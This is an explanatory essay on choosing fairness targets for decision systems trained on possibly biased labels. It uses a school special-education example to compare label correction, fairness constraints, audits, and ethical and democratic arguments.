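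## What each reading of the past tells a system to aim at

Schools, child protection agencies, courts and police all want to know something their files do not directly record. The cases differ in how closely the label matches the truth, whether people gain or lose when a system selects them, and how anyone could find out the truth.

| Decision | What it should track | Recorded label | Effect on the person selected | What could reveal the truth |
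|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special education for a reading problem | A disability that calls for special teaching | The school's classification | Mostly a benefit | New assessments of randomly chosen children |
| Special education for emotional disturbance | A serious emotional or behavioral disorder | The school's classification | Help, but also stigma and perhaps a separate classroom | New assessments that include direct observation |
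| Investigating a report of maltreatment | Danger to the child at home | Court-ordered removal | A burden on the family, possible protection for the child | Hospital records, or later harm among children whom lenient investigators left at home |
| Frisking someone | Whether the person has a weapon | Whether the officer found one | A burden | Frisk results, but only for people whom officers chose to frisk |
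| Detaining a defendant | Whether the person would commit another crime | A new arrest | A burden on the defendant, possible protection for others | Surveys of victims and drug users, which give rates for groups but not for individuals |
| Sending a patrol | Where crime happens | Crimes that residents report or officers discover | Protection for some residents, unwanted stops for others | Victim surveys in every neighborhood |

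A label can also be better for some decisions than for others. Evidence of unequal enforcement is stronger for drug crimes than for violent ones, and Fogliato and colleagues point out that less serious offenses make up most of the arrests in existing data. A tool that predicts any new arrest therefore learns mainly from the less reliable arrest records.

The experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* always model label bias as turning favorable labels into unfavorable ones for the disadvantaged group. Applying such results to special education requires first deciding whether a classification is favorable, which the parties dispute.

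### Five targets and their assumptions

In the earlier example, a school district classifies 150 of 1,000 children in group A and 100 of 1,000 in group B. On reading 1, 100 children in A have the need, so 50 of the classifications in A are wrong. On reading 2, A has 200 children with the need, and the district has missed 50 of them. The classifications in B are correct on both readings. A developer building a system for this district could choose among five targets.

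| Target | When it is right | Selections in A if the system selects 100 in B |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the labels | The labels are correct | 150 |
| Equalize selection rates | The groups have equal need | 100 |
| Equalize error rates, as measured against the labels | The labels are correct, or their errors do not distort the rates in question | Depends on the system's accuracy |
| Correct the labels | The developer has assumed the right rate of label errors | 100 on reading 1, 200 on reading 2 |
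| Limit the gap between groups | The true gap is a known fraction α of the recorded gap | At most 100 + 50α |

Developers adopt the first target by default whenever they train a program to match past decisions as closely as possible, though few people would defend that target in a district where those decisions are disputed. On either reading of the past, the system would repeat 50 mistakes.

Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, would be the right target on reading 1. Yeom and Tschantz calculate how much this target reduces accuracy when need does differ between the groups. They measure accuracy as the share of correct decisions in each group, averaged over the two groups, and prove that under equal selection rates it cannot exceed one minus half the true gap in need. On reading 2 the gap is 10 percentage points, so the limit is 95%. The district could reach 95% by selecting 100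 children in each group, which misses 100 children in A, or by selecting 200 in each, which wrongly selects 100 in B. These policies have the same accuracy but harm different children. The 95% figure also makes the first policy sound better than it is, since that policy misses half the children in A who have the need.

A developer who wants to narrow a gap also has to know which group is worse off. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested corrections to an early-warning system that flags struggling students for advisors. One method treated the smallest group, international students, as disadvantaged and gave them more favorable predictions, although the system already flagged them less often than domestic students. The share of struggling international students the system missed rose from 56% to 77%.

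### Which error rates survive bad labels

Equal error rates are a sound target if the labels are correct. If the labels are wrong, an auditor may still be able to measure one of the two error rates correctly.

If reading 2 is right and the district missed the 50 children at random, the 150 it classified are a representative sample of all 200 who have the need. A system that finds 80% of the 200 will also find about 80% of the 150, so an auditor who has only the files will get the false negative rate right. If the system also selects 40 children without the need, its true false positive rate is 5% (40 of 800). But the system will also have selected 40 children whose need the district missed. The auditor will count those selections as mistakes too and get a rate of 9.4% (80 of 850).

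Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, prove a general version of this. In their model, past decision-makers overlooked a fixed share of the qualified people in a disadvantaged group. A firm that uses the resulting data to equalize selection rates or false negative rates will still equalize them in reality, but a firm that tries to equalize false positive rates, or both error rates, will not. The result depends on the overlooked people being typical of all qualified people. If a district mostly overlooks quiet children with mild difficulties, the classified children don't represent all the children who qualify, and the auditor will get both rates wrong.

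On reading 1 the problem is reversed. If the 50 wrongly classified children are a random sample of the 900 who lack the need, the auditor will get the false positive rate right and the false negative rate wrong. Suppose the system finds 80% of the classified children in B, and the developer requires the same in A. The system must then select 120 of A's 150 classified children. Even if it finds all 100 who have the need, it must also select 20 of the 50 wrongly classified children. If nothing distinguishes those 50 from the other children without the need, the system will have to select about 40% of the 900 who lack it.

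### When a fairness constraint repairs the labels

*Equal opportunity* is a weaker form of equal error rates that equalizes only the false negative rate across groups. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under some kinds of label bias, a system trained on biased labels with this constraint learns the rule that is most accurate on the correct labels.

Suppose 3,000 majority and 1,000 minority applicants apply for jobs. The best available rule would accept half of each group. Of the people it accepts, 90% are qualified, compared with 10% of those it rejects. It therefore accepts 1,500 majority applicants, of whom 1,350 are qualified, and 500 minority applicants, of whom 450 are qualified. But past evaluators labeled 60% of qualified minority applicants as unqualified, at random, so only 180 of the 500 accepted minority applicants have a positive label.

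A system trained only to match the labels would reject all 500 qualified minority applicants, because rejecting them produces 180 apparent mistakes and accepting them produces 320. Equal opportunity prevents this because the system would then also have to reject every qualified majority applicant, which would raise the apparent mistakes in the majority group from 300 to 1,500. Among the rules that satisfy the constraint, the one with the fewest apparent mistakes is the best rule.

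Let r be the minority's share of the population, η the share of people whom the best rule gets wrong, and ν the share of qualified minority applicants with a wrong label. The method works if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

In the example, the left side is 0.53. If the minority is at most a third of the population and the best rule misclassifies fewer than a quarter of people, the method works for any ν below 1.

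The proof assumes that equal shares of the two groups are qualified and that past evaluators' only error was to overlook qualified minority applicants at random. For the school district, these assumptions describe a third possibility, distinct from readings 1 and 2, in which 150 children in each group have the need and the district has missed 50 in B. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of data if the most accurate rule already satisfies equal opportunity and meets a robustness condition. This could cover reading 2, where need differs, if the most accurate rule would find the same share of the children with the need in each group.

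Blum and Stangl report that demographic parity fails under their models, while Liao and Naghizadeh find that it holds up. The two papers' examples involve different errors. In Blum and Stangl's example, half of the qualified minority applicants are missing from the data, so the best rule appears to accept a smaller share of the minority than of the majority. If all the applicants are present and only their labels are wrong, the best rule still accepts the same share of each group.

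### When a fairness constraint does harm

Wang, Liu and Levy (2021) show in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* that equal opportunity can also hurt a group whose labels are correct. In one of their examples, a single rule must apply to two groups and can distinguish only four types of applicant.

| Type | Correctly labeled group | Mislabeled group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 unqualified | 300 unqualified |
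| 2 | 100 unqualified | 100 qualified |
| 3 | 100 qualified | 100 qualified |
| 4 | 100 qualified | 100 qualified |

A quarter of the labels in the second group are wrong, with some qualified people labeled unqualified and some unqualified people labeled qualified. Without a fairness constraint, the rule that best matches the labels accepts types 3 and 4, which is the right decision for everyone in the correctly labeled group. But the rule accepts everyone labeled qualified in that group and only half of the people labeled qualified in the second group.

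To equalize these figures, the system has to accept type 2 and reject either type 3 or type 4. It then accepts half of the qualified people in each group according to the labels, but actually accepts 100 of 200 in the correctly labeled group and 200 of 300 in the other. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in the correctly labeled group and stays at 83% in the other, so the constraint harms one group without helping the other overall.

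A second example in the paper is less convincing. In it, 70% of the unqualified people in one group have positive labels, and the constrained rule misclassifies half of the other group. But a single rule trained on those labels without the constraint would accept everyone, which also misclassifies half of that group.

Blum and Stangl's result and this counterexample are compatible because they assume different label errors. A developer who adds an equal-opportunity constraint without knowing which kind of error the labels contain could get either result.

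### Correcting the labels directly

If a developer knows how often the labels are wrong, it is simpler to correct for the errors during training. Blum and Stangl describe one method, which gives more weight to positive labels in the group with too few of them. They estimate the error rate by comparing the two groups, which works only if the groups have equal need. A developer who believed that 15% of children in each group had the need would count each classified child in B as about 1.59 children. If reading 1 is right, this weighting adds errors to the one group whose labels were already correct.

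*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets developers write such assumptions as explicit rules, for example that evaluators reject 10% of the people in poor neighborhoods who could repay a loan. The system then learns from the biased labels to predict the correct ones. In a simulation with a true bias rate of 30%, accuracy was highest when the system assumed that rate, and it fell only slightly when the assumed rate was a little too high or too low. It may therefore be enough to assume the right kind of bias at roughly the right rate. But the simulation did not test what happens when the bias runs in the opposite direction, which is the problem in the district.

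Adriaensen and colleagues also tested the method on labels from human annotators, whom earlier researchers had primed to underrate male students. With the students' actual exam results as the correct labels, the method was more accurate than the other corrections at predicting who would pass. The other corrections wrongly looked better when predictions were compared with the annotators' labels instead.

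The system usually cannot learn the error rate from the biased labels alone, because different combinations of classifier and error rate can fit them equally well. Adriaensen and colleagues recommend estimating the rate from background knowledge or a small set of cases with both kinds of label.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, instead propose training a separate model for each group and deleting cases whose label contradicts a confident prediction. In a simulation where label errors differed by group, this found more of the wrong labels than a single model for all groups. The method works best when errors stand out from correct labels. If evaluators consistently misjudge the same kind of child, the model will learn their mistake as the normal pattern, and the method will keep those labels.

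### Limiting how far a system widens a gap

Yeom and Tschantz propose limiting the difference between the groups' selection rates to α times the recorded difference, where α is the fraction of that difference that is real. They do not try to identify individual errors.

They also calculate how much accuracy a system loses if its developer sets α too low. If α is too low by d, the system's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, cannot exceed 1 − dg/2, where g is the recorded gap. The same formula applies to reading 2, where α is 2, so a district that chose α = 1 could be at most 97.5% accurate, because it would have to miss 50 children in A or wrongly select some in B.

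The limit does not guarantee that anyone gets help, because a system that selected nobody would have no gap and would pass for every α. This may be acceptable when selection is a burden, such as a frisk. When selection brings help, a developer also needs a minimum for how many children with the need the system must find.

In a later version of their paper, *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, Yeom and Tschantz (2021) add an argument against relying on calibration. Suppose a calibrated score gives every child in one group a 21% chance of having the need and every child in another group a 19% chance. A school that evaluates everyone above 20% will evaluate the whole first group and nobody in the second. The scores are accurate, but the cutoff turns a 2-point gap in need into a 100-point gap in evaluation rates.

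Yeom and Tschantz treat all these criteria as warning signs that should prompt an investigation. They decline to offer a program that forces a system to satisfy them, because it would address only the symptom and could introduce another kind of discrimination.

### Choosing a number under uncertainty

Suppose the district cannot find out which reading is correct, but has a system that ranks every child with the need ahead of every child without it. The district then only has to decide how many children in A to select.

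| Selected in A | Wrong selections on reading 1 | Children missed on reading 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

Let c be the cost of a wrong selection and m the cost of missing a child, which people with different values will set differently. Let p be the probability that reading 1 is correct. If the district selects n children, with n between 100 and 200, the expected cost is

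p × c × (n − 100) + (1 − p) × m × (200 − n).

Each additional selection adds pc to the expected loss and removes (1 − p)m. The district should select 200 if pc is smaller than (1 − p)m, which is true when p is below m/(m + c), and 100 if pc is larger. If missing a child is three times as bad as wrongly selecting one, the district should select 200 unless it is more than 75% sure of reading 1.

Selecting 150 as a compromise is therefore never better than both extremes. But it can be the best choice if the true number could also lie in between. Suppose there is a 25% chance that 100 children have the need, a 50% chance that 150 do, and a 25% chance that 200 do. If the two errors are equally bad, the district should select 150, because each of the first 150 children probably has the need and each child after them probably does not.

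A cautious district might prefer to keep the worst possible outcome as mild as it can. The worst outcome costs c(n − 100) on reading 1 or m(200 − n) on reading 2, whichever is larger, and it is mildest when the two are equal:

n = (200m + 100c)/(m + c).

If c = m, this gives 150, which matches the district's past decisions only because the two readings happen to lie equally far on either side of that number. If m = 3c, it gives 175. With the readings equally likely, this caution raises the expected cost to 75c, compared with 50c for selecting 200.

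*Fair Learning with Biased Labels* applies the same worst-case idea to training. It assumes that the labels contain errors that differ by group, and trains a system to do well even under an unfavorable assumption about the correct labels. In experiments on partly simulated data, this improved accuracy and fairness as measured on the correct labels.

Perfect ranking is an optimistic assumption, since the system must learn its ranking from the disputed labels. Suppose reading 1 is right, but the system cannot tell which 50 of the 150 classified children lack the need. If the district withdraws 50 classifications at random, about 17 withdrawals will be correct and 33 will take help from children who need it. That leaves about 33 wrong classifications and 33 missed children, for a total of about 67 errors, up from 50. Even a district that is certain of reading 1 should not withdraw classifications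 at random unless a wrong classification is more than twice as bad as a missed child.

### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

A developer who does not know how wrong the labels are can still calculate how much the errors matter. *Sensitivity analysis* varies a doubtful assumption to show how the conclusion changes, as Fogliato and colleagues did for hidden reoffending in the COMPAS data, and often produces a range, or *bounds*. In the district, if the true number in A is between 100 and 200 and the district has ranked the children correctly, its false positive rate is between 0% and 5.6% and its false negative rate is between 0% and 25%.

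*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of calculation. The user draws a diagram of how the records could have come to differ from the truth and sets a limit on the size of the error. A program then finds the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure that are consistent with the diagram, the limit and the records.

They checked standard fairness datasets for three problems. The label may be a poor substitute for the outcome of interest, some people may be missing from the data, or the decision-maker may influence the outcome, as when a bank charges some borrowers more interest and so makes them more likely to default. Every dataset they examined had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

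Fawkes and colleagues trained three types of classifier on 14 datasets to satisfy different fairness criteria, then calculated how far each criterion could be from holding if the data were flawed. Demographic parity was the most robust. Equality of false positive rates or of false negative rates was more fragile, and requiring both was more fragile still, because that measure takes the larger of the two gaps. Predictive parity, which compares how often positive predictions are correct, was the most fragile. On one dataset, a system passed the test of equal error rates, but the true gap could have been as large as mathematically possible if up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing.

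This is the worst case, and the real gap may be far smaller. But passing such a test is weak evidence of fairness unless someone can rule out errors of this size. An auditor can check demographic parity accurately because measuring selection rates requires no labels, but that does not make equal rates the right target. On reading 2, the district could confirm that it had selected exactly 100 children in each group and still have missed 100 children in A.

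Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds. If label errors are equally likely for everyone in a group who has the same true outcome, and no one has a false positive label, the records are enough to calculate the false negative rate exactly. This is why the auditor could measure it correctly on reading 2. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption gives a false sense of security. They recommend starting the analysis with few assumptions, then adding more to see which ones affect the result most.

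### What an audit buys

Collecting new information can help more than any of these methods. Suppose the district picks 100 unclassified children in A at random and evaluates them carefully. On reading 1, none of them has the need. On reading 2, 50 of the 850 unclassified children have it, so the evaluators should find about six and would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding none.

If the two readings were equally likely and the two kinds of error equally bad, the expected number of errors under the best choice without an audit would be 50. With the audit and perfect ranking, it would be close to zero. If the district evaluated only 30 children in the audit, it would have a 16% chance of finding none on reading 2, and the expected number of errors would be about eight.

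The audit is less precise about how many children were missed. Finding six out of 100 would be consistent with about 20 to 110 missed children in the whole group, and finding none would still be consistent with up to about two dozen.

Checking classified children would distinguish the two readings with less work. On reading 1, a third of them lack the need, so new evaluations of 20 should reveal about seven mistakes, while on reading 2 there should be none. But a district that checked only these children could not discover that it was also missing others. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows how much such misses can matter in a study of job advertisements that a language model had labeled as remote or not. Labeling errors reduced an estimated effect from 0.150 to 0.086. Removing the false positives did not help, but removing the misses, which a check of only the advertisements labeled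 as remote would have overlooked, brought the estimate back to 0.153. The paper recommends a small pilot audit of both kinds of case before deciding where to focus the remaining effort.

Evaluators also make mistakes, and because few unclassified children have the need, even a low error rate can account for much of what an audit finds. If evaluators wrongly find a need in 5% of the children who lack it, an audit of 100 unclassified children will find a need in about five on reading 1 and about 11 on reading 2. Chance alone could easily hide much of that difference. Parents may also refuse an evaluation, and if families of children who have the need refuse more often, the sample will no longer represent the group.

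Other agencies have fewer options. A child protection agency could investigate a random sample of the calls it would normally screen out, though this would intrude on families who had given no cause for concern. It could not ethically leave a random sample of endangered children at home. Police cannot lawfully frisk people at random to learn how many carry weapons. Courts could follow every defendant they release, but they would learn mainly about arrests.

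Even in a school, an audit works only if the evaluators agree on what counts as need. Suppose the 50 disputed children in A read badly because nobody taught them properly. In the sample of 100, an evaluator who follows the narrow legal definition of a learning disability would count none of these children as in need, while one who includes any child with that level of difficulty would count about six. The district has to choose the definition before the evaluations start, even if it has two evaluators assess each child independently without knowing how the school classified the child.

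## Ethical arguments for choosing a target while the facts are disputed

An audit can take a year, and some agencies cannot run a good one at all. Meanwhile, agencies have to decide which children to evaluate, which families to investigate and which defendants to detain. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several ways to choose a fairness target before anyone knows the facts.

### Equal treatment of equal need

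The simplest argument is that people with the same need should get the same treatment, whatever their group. A system should therefore estimate each person's need as accurately as possible and follow the estimate. If the groups then have different selection or error rates, those differences are not unfair in themselves.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends part of this view with a thought experiment. Each of 40 people receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coins will land heads. The best method uses each coin's label as that person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%, regardless of which room the person is in.

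In room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance of landing heads and eight have a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. If the coins land heads at exactly these rates, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
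| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |

The method is calibrated, but it fails demographic parity and equal error rates. Hedden concludes that fair prediction requires neither, because a perfectly fair method can violate both. He thinks it may require calibration, since otherwise the same score would be evidence of different things in different groups. He also says that failing the other two criteria can still be a warning sign, and that people can use fair predictions unjustly.

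The coins have correct labels, which the school district lacks. If reading 1 is right, the district's files are like coins that someone has mislabeled in one room. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, points out that accuracy always depends on the outcome a developer chose to predict. A correction that seems to make a system less accurate may make it better at finding the children who need help.

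Calibration against the files is also an easy target to meet. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that ordinary training often produces it without any fairness constraint, so a district that adopts this target may change nothing.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that even with correct labels, calibration does not give a score the same meaning for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. Suppose that 30% of Black children and 30% of white children with a certain score have the need. Among the Black children with that score, 20% of those in mostly white schools and 40% of those in other schools might have it. The score then overstates how likely a Black child in a mostly white school is to have the need, even though it is calibrated by race. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group,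 because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong could themselves be treated as a group. Developers can test calibration in smaller groups, but they must still decide which groups matter.

*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* questions whether fairness requires calibration. It argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard.

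These objections weaken calibration as a test, but a child who cannot read because of a disability still has a claim to help, no matter how many other children in the same group receive it. The accuracy argument is a good reason for the district to pay for an audit, but it does not settle which interpretation of the facts the district should assume without one.

### When injustice causes the need

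Suppose an audit shows that reading 2 is right, and that children in group A have twice the need because officials unjustly allowed lead and pollution in their neighborhoods. Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that such a history should affect how institutions treat people today.

Like Hertweck and colleagues, she separates injustice that makes the data wrong from injustice that the data accurately reflect. Better data collection would fix only the first problem.

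Hellman argues that decision-makers have a reason not to compound an earlier injustice, though other reasons can outweigh it. They compound an injustice when they treat it, or its immediate effects, as a reason to do something that worsens the harm. In one of her examples, a life insurer charges a victim of domestic abuse more because abused women are more likely to die. In another, an employer rejects Aliyah because she lacks skills that her unjustly funded school failed to teach.

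In both examples the victim loses something. A school that gives extra teaching to a child with lead poisoning also responds to an injustice, but it reduces the harm. By Hellman's test, the school is more likely to compound the injustice by turning the child away. The exclusionary clause for learning disabilities can do this, since it makes economic disadvantage a reason to refuse a child the classification. The refusal does less harm if another program provides the help.

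Hellman's principle is harder to apply when protecting one victim harms another. If discrimination has left a family poor, and poverty has made the home dangerous, removing the child adds to the parents' losses, while leaving the child there adds to the child's. The principle gives the agency a reason to look for an option that harms neither, such as housing aid, but it doesn't settle the case if no such option exists.

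*Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* argues that algorithm-assisted decisions rarely violate some versions of this duty. If the duty applied only when a decision-maker treated the injustice itself as a reason, it would cover the insurer but not Aliyah's employer. Hellman extends it to decisions based on the injustice's immediate effects so that it covers both, but it is unclear which effects count as immediate. For example, a child's reading score may reflect lead exposure ten years earlier along with everything that has happened since.

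Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, prefers an argument about future effects. Inequality does extra damage when it tracks race. Employers start to treat race as a sign of skill, and people who expect rejection invest less in their skills, which confirms the stereotype. Segregation concentrates the losses, and stigma makes the public less willing to help. Even an employer who could predict performance perfectly would reproduce this pattern by always hiring the best candidates. Eidelson thinks this is a reason to give up some accuracy.

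The two arguments can favor different people. Hellman's argument covers a white child with a brain injury from abuse, although the case has nothing to do with racial inequality. Eidelson's covers policies that affect Black children whose disabilities are due only to bad luck. Under Eidelson's argument, the results of special education classification matter more than its rate. Classifying more Black children could reduce racial inequality if extra teaching helps them finish school, but could increase it if the label is stigmatizing and brings little help.

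### When injustice supports demographic parity

Hertweck and colleagues argue that a system should not always equalize selection rates when groups were born with equal potential and injustice has since made them differ. In their medical example, discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so their babies more often develop a severe disorder. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes migraines. A perfectly accurate test would select more mothers from this group for treatment. To equalize the rates, doctors would have to withhold treatment from someone who needed it or give it to someone who did not, and nobody would be better off.

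The example works because the accurate decision is best for each person. Special teaching for children with lead poisoning is similar, since a child who does not need it gains little. Hiring is different, because most rejected applicants would have been better off with an offer. Past injustice is therefore a stronger argument for demographic parity in hiring than in special education for reading problems.

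In a second example, drones rescue people after a flood. Sending most of the drones to the crowded city, where most of one group lives, saves the most lives but leaves people in the suburbs with very little chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think more equal chances would be fairer even if no injustice caused the groups to live apart, because everyone needs rescue equally. They would accept a compromise that gives up some equality to save more lives. By similar reasoning, a police department could send some patrols to areas where they would prevent fewer crimes.

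### What a mistake costs

In a 1953 paper, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the evidence scientists need before they accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

By the same reasoning, a teacher who thinks a boy has a 40% chance of having a reading disability should probably get him help, but a judge who thinks a defendant has a 40% chance of committing a minor crime has a much weaker case for jail. As *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* notes, a false positive is bad for an offender and a false negative is good. In the reading case, a false negative leaves a boy with a disability without help, which usually does more harm than a false positive does to a boy without one.

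Doubt about the records therefore has opposite implications for services and sanctions. Officials who suspect, but cannot prove, that their records exaggerate a group's need or risk have a reason to accept some unnecessary selections if selection mostly brings help, but to give the records less weight if it brings punishment. A state could, without contradiction, keep offering reading help to more Black children while detaining fewer defendants on the basis of past drug arrests.

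A sanction can do so much harm that the dispute over bias hardly matters. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, removing racial bias from the arrest records would not make these tools good enough. But people who have never been in jail may misjudge what it is like, and people's preferences for themselves do not determine how much risk a judge may impose on others.

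The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report a probability and leave others to decide what to do. A developer could likewise supply a risk score and let the agency choose the threshold. Heather Douglas answered this kind of objection in a 2000 paper about research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumors, so they had to decide which mistake to risk before anyone could calculate a probability. Developers face the same problem when they choose the label a model is trained to predict. Whatever threshold Allegheny County chose, its tool might have ranked families differently if its builders had trained it on hospital injuries instead of removals.

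The same error can also harm some people more than others. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022), in *Proceed with Caution*, imagine a lender refusing two similar applicants, Ana, who is Black, and Betty, who is white. The refusal may harm Ana more because she also faces unfair decisions elsewhere. Using an average harm for each kind of error would hide this difference.

### Who should have to prove their case

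Even if neither side can prove its account, one account could be the default. People who presume equality can argue that false claims about racial difference have a long history of causing harm, so anyone who asserts a difference should have to prove it. *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism* (Watson-Daniels, 2024) describes what the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva calls *naturalization*, the habit of treating racial inequality as natural. For example, someone might attribute segregated neighborhoods to people's preference for living among others like themselves and ignore the history of discriminatory housing policy. A developer who treats recorded gaps as natural makes a similar mistake.

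People who trust the records can reply that trained staff examined each child, and that overriding thousands of their judgments also requires evidence. Presuming equality is also hard to reconcile with an emphasis on past injustice, because if poverty and pollution harm children, groups more exposed to them should have greater need. Eidelson similarly argues that if predictions were no more pessimistic for disadvantaged groups, either the algorithm would be distorted or the groups would not really be disadvantaged.

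Neither default is neutral. If reading 2 is correct, the district would miss some of the children in A who have the need, whether it presumed equality and selected 100 children in each group or trusted the records. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) adds that data cannot show whether a causal effect is justified. Suppose gender affects how much researchers publish, and universities promote those who publish more. Traag and Waltman would call the result unfair if gender should not have affected publishing, even if the promotion rule is fair.

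*Moral encroachment* is the view that the moral stakes affect how much evidence a person needs for a belief. Rima Basu, who defends this view, argues that racist beliefs can wrong people even if nobody acts on them. Hedden recalls a case that Basu and others discuss. In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at his club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Even if most Black men at the club were staff, defenders of moral encroachment would say that this was not enough to justify her belief that Franklin was too. On this view, a caseworker would also need more than a statistical pattern to conclude that a Black family was dangerous.

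Critics such as Georgi Gardiner think that whether a belief is justified depends only on the evidence. They can still criticize the woman for overlooking other evidence or for acting on a guess. Moral encroachment also doesn't settle which of the two readings of the district's records to accept, because a mistake either way could be morally harmful. Believing that group A has greater need could stigmatize its children, but denying it could leave 100 of them without help.

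It is better to place the burden of proof on the party that can obtain the evidence. The district controls the files and employs the evaluators, so it can order an audit, while a parent cannot. If the district relies on disputed records for years without checking them, it has a weak claim to the benefit of the doubt.

### Caution and its costs

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that uncertainty should make officials slower to trust an algorithm. They start from the principle that justice requires treating like cases alike. A lending model may give the same score to a single mother who lost work because she had no affordable child care and to someone who faced no such obstacle. In their view, the lender should consider whether this difference matters before treating them alike.

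Deciding what treatment a person should get purely from an algorithm's output has been called *doxastic negligence*. Officials should ask what other options they have, how much the person could lose, and whether their own biases might distort their judgment. If they cannot tell how much injustice has affected someone, they should seek more information and give that person the benefit of the doubt in the meantime.

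This advice could slow almost every decision in an unjust society, and waiting often preserves the status quo. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that quick decisions have little value if they spread injustice. They also allow officials to act before they are certain, as long as the officials keep reviewing their decisions. For example, a lender could approve more loans for disadvantaged groups while it gathers better information.

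Giving the benefit of the doubt works for a loan, where it means approving the application. In child protection, giving it to the parents may put the child at risk. In special education, it could mean either assuming that a boy has no disability or giving him help in case he does. A school can partly avoid the problem with steps that are easy to reverse, such as extra reading lessons while staff observe him. Removing a child from home is much harder to reverse, and caseworkers cannot wait for better data when a child is in immediate danger.

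An agency could also decide not to automate. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, separates the question of whether to use such a system at all from how it treats different groups. A developer who has only an untrustworthy label may do best to build nothing. But the agency will still make the decisions some other way. In Allegheny County, the racial gap in investigations was larger before screeners had the tool.

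Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach rely on human deliberation to correct algorithms, but they assume that people's biases are more likely to support existing injustice than to oppose it. That assumption is also a reason to distrust purely human decisions. Adding a human to an automated system does not guarantee fairness. Narayanan cites research on Kentucky, where a risk tool benefited white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more than judges in racially mixed cities.

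### Who should choose

If informed people still disagree after hearing all these arguments, the remaining question is who may decide for everyone. Narayanan thinks democratic politics, including public debate as well as elections, should determine how large a racial gap is acceptable. He discusses how Amazon chose neighborhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. Amazon said it considered cost and efficiency, but an investigation found that the share of Black residents living in eligible areas was less than half the share of white residents. Amazon cannot use a statistical definition to determine how much responsibility it has for correcting centuries of injustice. A further problem for public agencies is that engineers who choose a system's goals have no authority to do so on the public's behalf.

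A legislature cannot simply give developers a list of values, however. Narayanan draws on a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials discover how they rank competing values only by comparing specific policies. A school board would find it hard to choose an abstract number such as α, but it could more easily compare plans to select 100, 150 or 200 children in group A if it saw how many mistakes each plan would cause under each reading. The board could then vote on which mistakes to risk, though that vote could not establish how many children have the need.

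Majority rule does little to protect groups that majorities have treated unjustly. Narayanan acknowledges that redistribution remains unpopular in the United States, and he urges researchers to try to change public opinion instead of hiding value judgments in technical definitions. He also recognizes that some advocates reply that the people affected have already waited long enough.

Democratic choice therefore needs to come with rights that a majority cannot easily override and a way for individuals to challenge decisions. Narayanan notes that governments have often used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud without giving them a chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, the resulting scandal led the cabinet to resign in 2021. Appeals are less useful to a child whom a system overlooks, because the family may never learn that there was a decision to challenge. Random audits could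 find some of these children.

Official positions also change, as federal policy on special education has done repeatedly. Voters must be able to change policy, but a system can keep following an old policy if that policy's assumptions are hidden in the training data. An agency can reduce this problem by publishing the assumptions, the evidence for them and the errors it accepts. When officials later change the assumptions, the public can check whether they have new evidence or only different priorities.

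### Making less depend on the classification

Narayanan argues more broadly that fairness is a property of the whole decision process, not just the algorithm. Companies that sell hiring software advertise audits for bias, but he knows of no independent tests of whether the products predict job performance. Even perfectly unbiased software could make applicants perform for a useless machine. He calls algorithmic fairness in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because the software itself distracts employers from a hiring process that does not work.

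In a related criticism, Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) that many researchers imagine a fair world, pick one way the real world differs from it, and try to remove that difference. This approach can ignore how the difference arose, who is responsible for correcting it, and how the correction would affect people. Equal classification rates might be normal in a just society, but a district that imposed them today could take help away from children already harmed by injustice.

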